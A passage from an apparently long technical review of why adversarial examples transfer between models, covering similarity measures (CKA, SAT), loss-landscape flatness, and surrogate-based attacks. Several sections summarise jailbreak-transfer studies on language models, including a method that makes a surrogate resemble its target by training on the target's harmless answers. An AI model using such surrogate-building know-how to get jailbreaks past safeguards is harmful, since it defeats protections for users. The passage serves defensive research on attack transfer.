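| All, untargeted | −25% | 4% |

The claim of more than 90% accuracy applies only to the targeted versions of two groups of attacks. Success rates in both groups had a standard deviation of about three percentage points across networks, so there was little variation to predict. Still, the tree did much better than a constant guess, which would have been within one percentage point of the actual rate roughly a fifth of the time.

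The layer counts may explain why. Most of the 20 networks have different numbers of layers, so a tree can use the number to identify the target model and base its prediction on the success of attacks against that model in the training data. The random split almost certainly put every network in both the training and test data. If success on these attacks depended mainly on the target model, the tree could predict it well without using the similarity score. If the "success rate" was really the target model's accuracy on barely altered images, it would depend almost entirely on the target model.

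The two groups with the highest accuracy probably have a second leak. Each group contains two attacks, which would give 760 results across 380 ordered pairs of networks, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of 152 results, a fifth of that total. The tree's inputs did not include the attack, so it could learn a pair's result for one attack in training and repeat it for the other attack in the test set.

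Untargeted FGSM is a more demanding test because its success rates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The tree's squared error on this attack was more than twice that of a constant guess. The failure on all attacks combined is less informative, because no model could predict such a mixture well without knowing which attack it was predicting.

Klause and Bunzel inspected the tree and found no clear pattern that could explain its accuracy. Training a tree on the layer counts alone and holding out whole networks would both help, but the study reports neither check.

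### Testing a product against similar and dissimilar surrogates

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, which Bunzel co-wrote later in 2025, proposes a CKA-based procedure for companies that must document the security of an AI product. Nobody can test every possible adversarial example, so the paper recommends tests that cover regions of adversarial examples with as little overlap as possible. Mapping those regions is also infeasible, so the procedure uses CKA as a stand-in.

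The company would choose at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one with a CKA score of about 0.55 or more with its product and at least one with a score of about 0.35 or less. It would then attack the product with adversarial examples made on the surrogates and estimate the overall risk by regression. If it used DBS instead of CKA, the suggested thresholds would be 0.7 and 0.45.

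The proposal reports no experiment. It cites the study of 20 networks as showing that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks, but the evidence for this is the decision tree's results. That study uses "black-box" for attacks that don't use the *surrogate's* gradients. Most transfer attacks do use them, and for those the tree did worse than a constant guess.

The thresholds also come from the range of scores in that study, and both lie about two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about four of the 190 pairs would count as similar and about four as dissimilar. At least 12 of the 20 networks would then have no similar surrogate.

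Using surrogates with both high and low CKA scores is still sensible in case similarity predicts transfer poorly, but random selection would also provide variety. Choosing surrogates by CKA score is justified only if they expose more failures than the same number chosen at random, and nobody has published that comparison.

### Language models within and across families

Studies of language models have found stronger correlations. The attack in these studies is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it has been trained to refuse. Success means a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

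Wertheizer and colleagues prepared attacks on 20 language models and tested them on the others, using 100 harmful requests for most pairs of models. They compared the transfer rates with CKA and three other measures of how similarly the models represent harmful prompts.

- Variance explained is how well a linear formula predicts one model's activations from the other's.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) asks whether the two models rank pairs of prompts in the same order of closeness.
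- The distance ratio compares how clearly each model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The table gives the rank correlations with transfer for 13 of the models, after averaging the two directions for each pair. The models fall into three families, which Wertheizer and colleagues call Mistral, Llama and Eastern.

| Measure | Within families (26 pairs) | Across families (52 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
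| CKA | +0.910 | −0.336 |
| Variance explained | +0.722 | −0.509 |
| RSA | +0.739 | −0.685 |
| Distance ratio | +0.571 | −0.298 |

More similar models shared more attacks within families, but across families the relation was reversed for all four measures. On these figures, an attacker who had to choose a surrogate from another family would have done better with a less similar one.

The full matrix of transfer rates suggests why. The Mistral models are easier to attack. Attacks on them from the Llama and Eastern families succeeded 44% of the time on average, whereas attacks in the other direction succeeded 10% of the time. The Mistral models have RSA scores of 0.14 or less with the other two families, so their vulnerability raises the average transfer rate for these dissimilar pairs to 27%. Llama and Eastern models are much more similar to each other, with scores of at least 0.72, but the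 average transfer rate between them is 8%.

The same imbalance inflates the correlations among same-family pairs. Averaged over both directions, transfer rates are at least 29% for all 15 Mistral pairs and at most 19% for the 11 pairs from the other two families. The Mistral pairs' CKA scores also round to 1.00, while the lowest score in the Llama family is 0.92. If every Mistral pair also ranked above every other pair on CKA, that alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.73, even with no relation inside any family. The reported 0.91 is higher, so there may also be a relation inside the families, but in the Mistral family it would have to come from differences in the third decimal place of CKA. Among the ten Llama pairs, the published RSA scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with transfer, which could easily occur by chance with so few pairs.

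Wertheizer and colleagues also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral model whose attacks worked well on related models but which was hard to attack itself. They argue that this asymmetry is unrelated to similarity and only adds noise. Including Hermes-2 lowers the within-family correlation for CKA to 0.783. The lower figure is a fairer guide, because asymmetry of this kind is a large part of what a predictor of transfer has to handle.

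For individual target models, the surrogate's family made little difference. The averages below come from the published matrix and include Hermes-2 as a surrogate.

| Target model | Attacks from its own family | Attacks from other models |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat (Mistral) | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Zephyr (Mistral) | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Starling (Mistral) | 54.3% | 44.4% |
| Orca-2 (Llama) | 24.8% | 25.6% |
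| Vicuna (Llama) | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 (Llama) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Within the Mistral and Llama families, related surrogates have the largest advantage when Starling is the target, and about half of that advantage comes from OpenChat, whose RSA score with Starling rounds to 1.00. Attacks made on OpenChat succeeded against Starling 78% of the time, about as often as attacks made on Starling itself (75%), so near-copies do share attacks. For the other models in the table, a forecaster could predict the transfer rate quite well from the target model alone, and knowing that the surrogate was a relative would add almost nothing.

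### Does making models less similar stop transfer?

Deliberately changing similarity should give better evidence than a correlation. AnchorRep, the method the study is named after, trains a small add-on to a language model that lowers the CKA score between the model's activations on harmful prompts and those of another, unchanged model. The training objective also pushes the activations towards those that accompany a refusal and preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. On a Mistral model, the share of transferred attacks that succeeded fell from 36% to 1.1%.

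The reduction in transfer did not depend on CKA, since pushing the model towards refusal was enough to stop the attacks. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the CKA term and kept the rest, transfer fell to 0%. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for the full method, so including the CKA term at the right strength made the defence more usable.

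The CKA scores on the attack prompts support the same conclusion. The score with the other model was 0.353 under the full method and 0.358 without the CKA term. On harmful prompts without an attack, the scores were 0.277 and 0.576, so the term changed the activations a great deal there but hardly at all on the attack prompts, which were the inputs that mattered for transfer.

### Does making models more similar increase it?

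Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried the opposite intervention. They first compared 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection, sampled ten answers per prompt, and had another language model score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

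Their similarity measure uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The score is the number of neighbour relations found in both models divided by the number found in either. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the score, which is also true of CKA. The score depends only on which prompts are close together, so a few features with very large variance can't dominate it through their squared variances, as they can in CKA. They do still influence the distances.

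They correlated this score with the probability that a prompt that worked on the target model had a higher average score on the surrogate than a prompt that didn't. This probability is 0.5 if strength on the surrogate is no guide to success on the target, and 1 if it is a perfect guide. Unlike a transfer rate, it can be 1 even if transfer is rare. If 50 of 100 prompts are strong on the surrogate and only the five strongest work on the target, the ranking is perfect but nine in ten strong prompts fail to transfer.

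Highly similar pairs never had a low value on this measure, but dissimilar pairs had both low and high values. High similarity may therefore be a reasonable sign that a prompt's strength on the surrogate will carry over, but low similarity doesn't rule this out. Angell and colleagues report a tighter relation among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though they give no correlation coefficient. Only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, so pairs of closely related models could account for much of the trend. Angell and colleagues also chose which layer to compare because it best predicted transfer, and they averaged the two directions, which removes any asymmetry.

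For the intervention, they took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the trained model's original refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them. When they trained Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's answers, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the newly trained model then worked better on the model that had supplied the answers. This was true both for the existing collection of prompts and for new attacks developed on the trained model.

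This is the best evidence in this area that an attacker can deliberately improve a surrogate, and the method required only harmless queries to the target model. It extends to language models what *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* did with classifiers in 2016. It is weaker evidence that similar activations cause the improvement, because training on another model's answers changes a model's outputs, style and willingness to comply as well as its activations. Similarity also rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that the patterns differed because they measured similarity at a single layer.

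A useful control would be to train the surrogate on a third model's answers and check whether attacks on the original target model improve just as much. Another test would be to measure transfer after their attempts at training within a family, which hardly changed the similarity score. If transfer rose anyway, something other than the measured similarity must be responsible. They report no transfer rates for those attempts.

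Overlapping training data could also produce both similar activations and shared weaknesses. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models*, as evidence that it does.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Gupta and colleagues argue that similar activations matter only for attacks that change the activations directly, which need the two models' internal directions to line up. For an attack on the input to transfer, the two models have to respond to inputs in the same way, but their activations can differ.

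Their calculation for the second kind also exposes another limit of CKA. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but one has its activations rotated at random and its final layer adjusted to match. Their CKA score is exactly 1. Now take the change to the first network's activations that does the most damage and apply it to the second. With $H$ units, the expected size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

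$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 512 units this is 3.5%, and the effect is equally likely to help or harm the second network. So even a perfect CKA score does not guarantee the alignment such an attack needs.

One experiment compared perturbations added to images with perturbations added to activations, using ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy that differed only in their random seed. The image perturbations transferred well between the networks, but the activation perturbations mostly failed on networks other than the ones they were made for, apart from some success at the first layer. In language models, learned inputs that bypass the text tokens also mostly failed to transfer, even between models of the same width.

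The distinction matters most for models that accept both images and text. Two 2024 studies had found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 such models through text, preparing each attack on two models and testing it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and attacks showed some sign of transferring better to models built on the same language model as the ones they were prepared on. Sharing the component that processes images made little or no difference. The team also produced image jailbreaks that transferred, but only between models with very similar activations at the point where the image enters the language model.

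They explain this by treating an image as a change to the language model's activations rather than as an ordinary input. That treatment fits if "the model" means the language model alone, but an image is an ordinary input to the complete system. By their proof, two complete systems that respond identically to every combination of image and text would share every image jailbreak, however different their activations. When image jailbreaks fail to transfer, the systems must therefore respond differently to altered images, plausibly because they feed images into their language models differently. Similar activations at that one point do seem to help an attack transfer.

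## Does a model's position in the loss landscape matter?

Mao and colleagues suggested that pretraining leaves the surrogate at a different optimum from the service's model, which would explain why it lowered the misclassification rate on commercial services and raised the matching rate. On this view, two models are similar if training has brought them to the same place in the loss landscape.

"Loss landscape" can mean two things, because the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. Each point is a model in the weight landscape, where training lowers the loss, and an image in the input landscape, where an attack raises it. Two models with different architectures have separate weight landscapes but can take the same images. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided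 Sampling* (2025), for example, describes flat maxima for adversarial examples in terms of small changes to the model's parameters, although an attack changes only the image.

### The local-optimum hypothesis, step by step

The argument by Mao and colleagues has five steps.

1. In a random landscape, the number of local optima grows exponentially as the loss falls.
2. By analogy, it also grows exponentially with the complexity of the task, so classifying objects into ten classes has many more optima than classifying faces into two.
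3. Pretraining makes the surrogate more accurate but leads it to a different optimum from the target model's.
4. The two decision boundaries are then less alike, which lowers the misclassification rate.
5. Targeted success depends less on the boundary than on the direction towards the chosen class. A surrogate that does better at the task has a more similar direction, which raises the matching rate.

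They acknowledge that they did not test the second step. They also made no measurements that would show which optimum a surrogate had reached.

The first step comes from a review by Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2019), *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*. The review instead claims that in a random landscape with very many dimensions, minima with a high loss are exponentially rare *relative to saddle points*. The gradient is zero at both kinds of point, but the loss curves up in every direction at a minimum and down in some directions at a saddle point. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) adds that nearly all minima are likely to have an error close to the lowest possible one. Neither result means that the number of minima keeps growing as the loss falls. *On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) reports that a physical model some researchers use as a stand-in for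 neural networks has essentially no minima below a certain level. Bahri and colleagues warn that the assumptions connecting this model to real networks are unlikely to hold.

The second step is only an analogy, and it could support the opposite conclusion. If a harder task leaves a network with a higher loss after training, we would expect it to have fewer optima by the first step.

Even a huge number of optima would not explain why pretraining makes untargeted attacks worse, because it would not make pretrained surrogates less like the service's model than surrogates trained from scratch. Those surrogates also end at some optimum, and it is no more likely to be the one the service's model reached.

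Another problem is that Mao and colleagues trained only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates for the object task. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021) names this practice as a notable exception to the rule that loss surfaces have many local minima. Fine-tuning therefore could not have led these surrogates to one of many optima. The original pretraining could have, but it was on a different task with 1,000 classes. For the gender task, Mao and colleagues retrained every layer, so there could have been many optima, yet pretraining helped attacks in both directions.

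The fifth step is also doubtful, because targeted attacks depend on a boundary too, the one around the chosen class.

Two models at "different optima" might be at different points in one valley. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the weight landscape as connected wide valleys rather than discrete basins. Two trained networks can be far apart and still be connected by a path along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity.

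### Why the distance between weights is not a measure of similarity

The obvious way to compare positions is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. This is impossible if the architectures differ, because the two lists of weights have different lengths and no natural pairing. Within one architecture the distance exists but can be badly misleading. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

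$$f(x) = 2\max(0, 3x) + 5\max(0, -x)$$

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has weights (3, −1, 2, 5), listed with the incoming ones first. Swapping the two hidden units gives (−1, 3, 5, 2). The two networks compute the same function, so they share every adversarial example, but the distance between their weights is $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1. A network whose weights are all zero, which returns 0 for every input, is only $\sqrt{39}$, about 6.2, from the original.

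A layer with 512 units has 512! such orderings. A researcher could reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, but some differences that don't affect the function would remain. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves $f$ unchanged. The forum essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that when different weights give the same function, the function is the right thing to study. For transfer, that means studying boundaries, gradients and answers.

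### Surrogates sampled around a trained model

The region of weight space around a surrogate can still affect how well its adversarial examples transfer. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another five to ten epochs at a constant, high learning rate, which pushed it out of its original minimum. They saved the weights four times per epoch, then ran an iterative attack that used a different saved model at each step. The table gives misclassification rates on 2,000 ImageNet images for four of their eight target models.

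| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Copies with random noise added to the weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average of the saved weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All saved models | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

The surrogate and the ResNet-50 target came from separate training runs, so they presumably ended at different optima. Yet 95.4% of the adversarial examples still transferred, so a different optimum is probably not much of an obstacle in itself.

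Gubri and colleagues attribute part of the gain to flatness. A model lies in a flat region of the loss landscape if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. They measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue was 558 for the original network, 168 on average for the saved models and 30 for the network with averaged weights.

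To explain why this would help, they propose that the surrogate's and target's losses have similar shapes over the *input* but are slightly shifted. An attack finds a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the peak has height $h$ and curvature $c$, and the target model's peak is a distance $\delta$ away, the target model's loss at the adversarial example is about

$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2$$

With $h = 5$ and $\delta = 1$, the remaining loss is only 1 for a sharp peak with a curvature of 8, but 4.5 for a flat one with a curvature of 1. In plots averaged over 500 images, the flatter surrogate did have wider peaks over the input, and its contours looked like a shifted version of the ResNet-50 target's. Gubri and colleagues expect the argument to work best for models with similar architectures.

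Flatness explains only part of transfer. Individually, the saved models were flatter than the original network, but their adversarial examples transferred less well, and Gubri and colleagues conclude that a single flat model from the collection is not enough. The directions in which the saved weights differed from their average also mattered, since using all the saved models beat adding random noise to the averaged weights by 16.1 percentage points on average.

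Gubri and colleagues also took these directions from one training run and applied them around the averaged weights from another. The resulting surrogate did 8.6 points better than one that used random noise, but 7.5 points worse than one that used its own directions. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on which optimum the surrogate occupies.

They also followed a straight line in weight space from the original network to the averaged one, and the adversarial examples became more damaging to the target models along the way. This is the study's closest test of mode connectivity, but both ends of the line are surrogates, and a test of similarity would need a path from the surrogate to the target model. Evidence on shared pretraining is also thin. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, sharing a language model seemed to help transfer somewhat, but sharing an image component hardly mattered.

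### Flatness and the peak in transfer during training

Miller and Vosoughi had found that transfer can peak before training ends. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested whether the learning rate was the cause. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten target models, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55. They also trained surrogates with a single drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak moved with the drop each time, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak.

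Sharpness in weight space also fell abruptly each time the learning rate dropped, then slowly rose again while transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues picture a network that bounces between the sides of a valley until the learning rate drops, then descends into the valley and gradually settles into a deep, narrow hole. We can't conclude from the timing alone that flatness causes transfer, because a drop in the learning rate also changes much else about a network.

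They also tested a rival explanation, that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. Using the data sets of Ilyas and colleagues, they trained one surrogate mostly on robust features and another mostly on non-robust ones. Transfer from both peaked early and then declined, whereas under the rival explanation transfer from the second should have kept improving with training. This counts against a simple trade-off between the two kinds of feature, although the data sets separate them only approximately.

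Training for flatness directly is a stronger test. SAM, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues also used, minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|e\| \le \rho} L(\theta + e)$$

Gubri and colleagues found that a $\rho$ of 0.3, six times the original setting, worked best for transfer. The table gives the average misclassification rate over ten target models for ResNet-50 surrogates at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

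| Surrogate's training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped at the best epoch | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Averaged weights from the last quarter of training | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | 48.8% | 85.5% |
| Adaptive variant of SAM with a large $\rho$ | 53.1% | 85.7% |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gain. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with the large $\rho$ was 67.9% accurate, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. Strongly constraining the weights isn't enough to produce it either, since a heavier penalty on large weights made surrogates worse.

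Still, SAM may help for reasons other than flatness in weight space. Zhang and colleagues found that it also raised gradient alignment and smoothness, both of which concern the input. Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled, which makes it a poor measure for comparing unrelated networks. In the small network above, multiplying an incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 makes the second derivative with respect to the outgoing weight 100 times as large without changing the network's outputs. Scaling probably doesn't explain SAM's gains, though, because the adaptive variant, which accounts for the scale of the weights, did at least as well as plain SAM.

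Flatness in the weights and flatness over the input seem to contribute separately. On ImageNet, the ordinary surrogate reached 17.8% without reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), an attack that looks for flat regions over the input. RAP reached 26.2% from the ordinary surrogate and 56.2% from the SAM surrogate. This combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains from the two kinds of flatness. LGV, by contrast, gained hardly anything from starting with a SAM surrogate, rising from 53.5% to 54.7%. The more natural reading is that LGV and SAM largely overlap, or that LGV's extra training undoes the effect of SAM, though Gubri and colleagues take even this small gain as a sign that the two methods complement each other.

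### Flat peaks and nearby optima over the input

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, add a second quantity to flatness: how close the models' own optima are to the adversarial example. Let $C_i(x)$ be the negative of model $i$'s loss, so that a lower value means a more successful attack, and let $p_i$ be the local minimum of $C_i$ nearest to the adversarial example $x$. Since the gradient is zero at $p_i$,

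$$C_i(x) \approx C_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $p_i$. The last term is the damage lost because $x$ is not the best adversarial example for model $i$. Averaged over the possible target models, Chen and colleagues bound it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|^2\big]$$

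The first factor on the right is sharpness over the input, and the second is the average squared distance to the models' optima. An adversarial example should transfer well if both are small.

The bound requires curvature and distance to the optimum to be unrelated across models, which Chen and colleagues assume. It can fail if sharper models also have more distant optima. Suppose there are two equally likely target models in one dimension, one with curvature 1 and an optimum at distance 1, the other with curvature 9 and an optimum at distance 3. The left side, the average of curvature times squared distance, is $(1 + 81)/2 = 41$, but the right side, average curvature times average squared distance, is only $5 \times 5 = 25$. The approximation also needs a true local optimum near $x$, and a model whose loss keeps rising up to the edge of the perturbation budget may have none within reach.

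An attacker can't find the target model's optimum, so the attack works on several surrogates at once. To find a flat region, it first moves the image in the direction that most weakens the attack and then computes the next step from there. To bring the surrogates' optima closer, it takes small steps on one surrogate after another before making a larger step in the combined direction. Chen and colleagues justify the second part with another bound, for $n$ surrogates with input gradients $g_i$ and a constant $M$ that depends on their curvature:

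$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|x-p_i\|^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i<j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

Closeness of optima and gradient alignment are different properties. The left side of the bound can't be negative, so the bound can hold only where the dot products add up to zero or less. One such place is a joint optimum, where the surrogates' gradients cancel. With two surrogates, the gradients there are $g$ and $-g$, so their cosine is −1 however close the optima are. As $x$ approaches both optima, both gradients shrink and their dot product rises towards zero.

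Chen and colleagues tested 31 target image classifiers. Adding their method to a standard ensemble attack with momentum improved the success rate against the strongest defences by 30%. They also attacked eight object detectors with a single printed-style patch for every image, which cut the detectors' average precision to 9.85 on a scale of 100. The method also fooled Google's Bard, a chatbot that accepted images. They report that it flattened the landscape and raised the cosine between gradients. The results show that the attack works, but because it changes both quantities together, they don't show how much closeness contributes.

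Flatness over the input can't be sufficient for transfer, because the unaltered photograph may itself lie in a flat region where every model is right. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* similarly argues that an attack must keep the loss high as well as flat. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that flat peaks improved transfer but acknowledged that theory had not explained why, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) acknowledged the same gap. The bound in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* includes both flatness and the discrepancy between surrogates and target models, so an attack can fail at even a very flat peak if the models differ enough.

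### Which quantities describe a pair of models

A similarity measure has to depend on both models, and flatness depends only on the surrogate. LGV's collection of surrogates has the same flatness whichever target it is used against, yet attacks built on it fooled ResNet-50 on 95.4% of images and Inception-v3 on 25.3%. Like smoothness, flatness can help an attacker pick a good surrogate for targets in general, but the attacker can't use it to tell which target the surrogate resembles.

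| Quantity | What it describes | Main difficulty as a similarity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness over the weights | Surrogate alone | Same value for every target model |
| Flatness of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example | Surrogate, image and attack | Same value for every target model |
| Distance between weights | Pair of models | Requires one architecture, and changes when units are reordered |
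| Low-loss path between the models | Pair of models | Requires one architecture and both sets of weights |
| Closeness of optima over the input | Pair of models, for a given image | Requires the target model's loss |

Closeness of optima is the best candidate here, because it works across architectures and depends on what the models do rather than on how their weights are arranged. But finding the target model's optimum for an image amounts to attacking the target model directly. Chen and colleagues instead measure how close the surrogates' optima are to each other, and hope that the target model's optimum is nearby.

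### How to test the original explanation

Testing whether a model's position in the loss landscape matters requires access to its weights, which commercial services keep secret. A laboratory could make its own target models by fine-tuning a pretrained network, A, on ten classes. It could then compare three groups of surrogates with the same architecture: one trained from scratch, one starting from A, and one starting from B, a network pretrained separately on the same data. The laboratory would retrain only the last layer in half of the pretrained surrogates and every layer in the other half. All the perturbations should have the same length, so that differences in length can't affect the misclassification rate.

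The researchers would then match the hidden units of the surrogate and target models and look for the path between the models with the lowest peak in loss. They would also measure the inter-boundary distance in the attack's direction and the cosine between the two models' gradients for the chosen class. If Mao and colleagues are right, surrogates from B should have a higher barrier on that path and a larger inter-boundary distance than surrogates trained from scratch, and so a lower misclassification rate. But their gradients for the chosen class should align better with the target model's, and their matching rate should be higher. Surrogates from A, which start where the target models started, should have no such disadvantage in untargeted attacks.

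If surrogates from A and B do equally well, the optimum probably doesn't matter. If the two rates diverge only when the earlier layers stay frozen, the more likely cause is that the features never adapted to the task. To test the claim about complexity, the researchers could repeat the experiment with three, ten and 100 classes, keeping the number of training images the same. If the claim is right, the conflict between the two rates should grow with the number of classes.

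## Can measured transfer define similarity or forecast the next attack?

The measures discussed so far compare some other property of two models in the hope that it predicts transfer. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, instead use transfer to define similarity. They call two models similar if adversarial examples made on each fool the other.

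For models $A$ and $B$, let $X_{AB}$ be the images that both classify correctly, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the adversarial examples made from image $x$ on $A$ and on $B$. Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT) is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln \max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B)\neq y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}$$

The second term in the braces is the average of the two misclassification rates, in percent. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ keeps the logarithm finite when nothing transfers. If two models are identical and the attack always works, the score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

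Suppose examples made on $A$ fool $B$ on 60% of images, but examples made on $B$ fool $A$ on only 20%. The average is 40%, so the SAT score is $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. A pair with rates of 40% in both directions gets the same score, as does a pair with rates of 80% and 0%. An attacker using $A$ as the surrogate would beat the 40% average, while one using $B$ would reach only half of it. Real pairs can be this lopsided, as Wu and colleagues found with DenseNet-121 and VGG-13.

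### Sixty-nine models of nearly equal accuracy

Hwang and colleagues compared 69 public ImageNet classifiers. To limit the effect of accuracy gaps, they chose only models that were between 79% and 83% accurate. They attacked 5,000 images with 50 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The table gives average SAT scores. Each percentage is a score converted back into a two-way misclassification rate. The percentages are slightly low because the scores are averages of logarithms.

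| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

A typical pair from the 69 models therefore differs in accuracy by at most four percentage points but shares only about 15% of its adversarial examples. This is strong evidence against defining similarity by the accuracy gap, and it doesn't depend on the hand-made label dictionaries that complicate the study of commercial services.

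Hwang and colleagues grouped the models into ten clusters, a number they chose themselves. One cluster consists mostly of ResNets and close relatives. Another contains vision transformers that split the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, and two networks that split it the same way but use neither convolution nor attention. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is grouped with Swin-T and other transformers whose first layer uses 4-by-4 patches.

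To find out which design choices mattered, they described every model by 13 components and trained a program to predict SAT from the differences between models. The basic type of architecture mattered most. The design of the first layers and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the activation function, the normalization method or the use of attention. Depthwise convolution, which reduces the computation a network needs, hardly mattered. This ranking is approximate because the components tend to occur together. For example, most transformers share a normalization method and an activation function, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

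### Is SAT better than measuring boundaries?

SAT takes less computation to estimate reliably than the decision-region score of Somepalli and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues computed both for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten different samples. With about the same amount of computation, the standard deviation was 0.77 percentage points for SAT with 5,000 images and 1.54 for the decision-region score with 100 planes. But Somepalli and colleagues used 500 planes. If the error keeps shrinking with the square root of the number of planes, their score would be about as stable with 500 planes as SAT is with 5,000 images, but would take roughly five times the computation. The inter-boundary distance of Tramèr and colleagues was harder to use because the search for the boundary often failed to converge.

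A stable score doesn't necessarily measure similarity. Hwang and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true similarity of two architectures, so they tested SAT indirectly, reasoning that combining two models should remove more errors if the models are less alike. Over all 2,346 pairs, SAT had a correlation of −0.32 with the reduction in error, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In a comparison limited to eight models, SAT, unlike the two boundary measures, tracked the benefit of combining them. The practical gain was small, since five models from five different clusters reduced the error by 14.11% and five random models by 14.01%.

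### Why SAT can't explain transfer

A high SAT score for two ResNets doesn't explain why attacks transfer well between them, because the score only measures how well they transfer. The pointwise boundary argument has the same weakness. SAT is useful for describing models, and researchers can try to explain its scores with gradients, features or architecture.

Measured transfer could still forecast something that wasn't used to compute it, such as the success of a different attack. Hwang and colleagues report that, for eight models, SAT computed with PGD had a correlation of 0.98 with SAT computed with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. With an attack designed for transformers, made on ViT-S and tested on the other 68 models, the correlation was 0.91. A high correlation means that similar pairs stay similar, but their success rates could still change, for example from 40%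 under PGD to 80% under a stronger attack.

Even the order of the pairs may not carry over to other kinds of model. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested 60 detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They combined six standard networks with two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors. They then compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that did not, keeping the other properties fixed.

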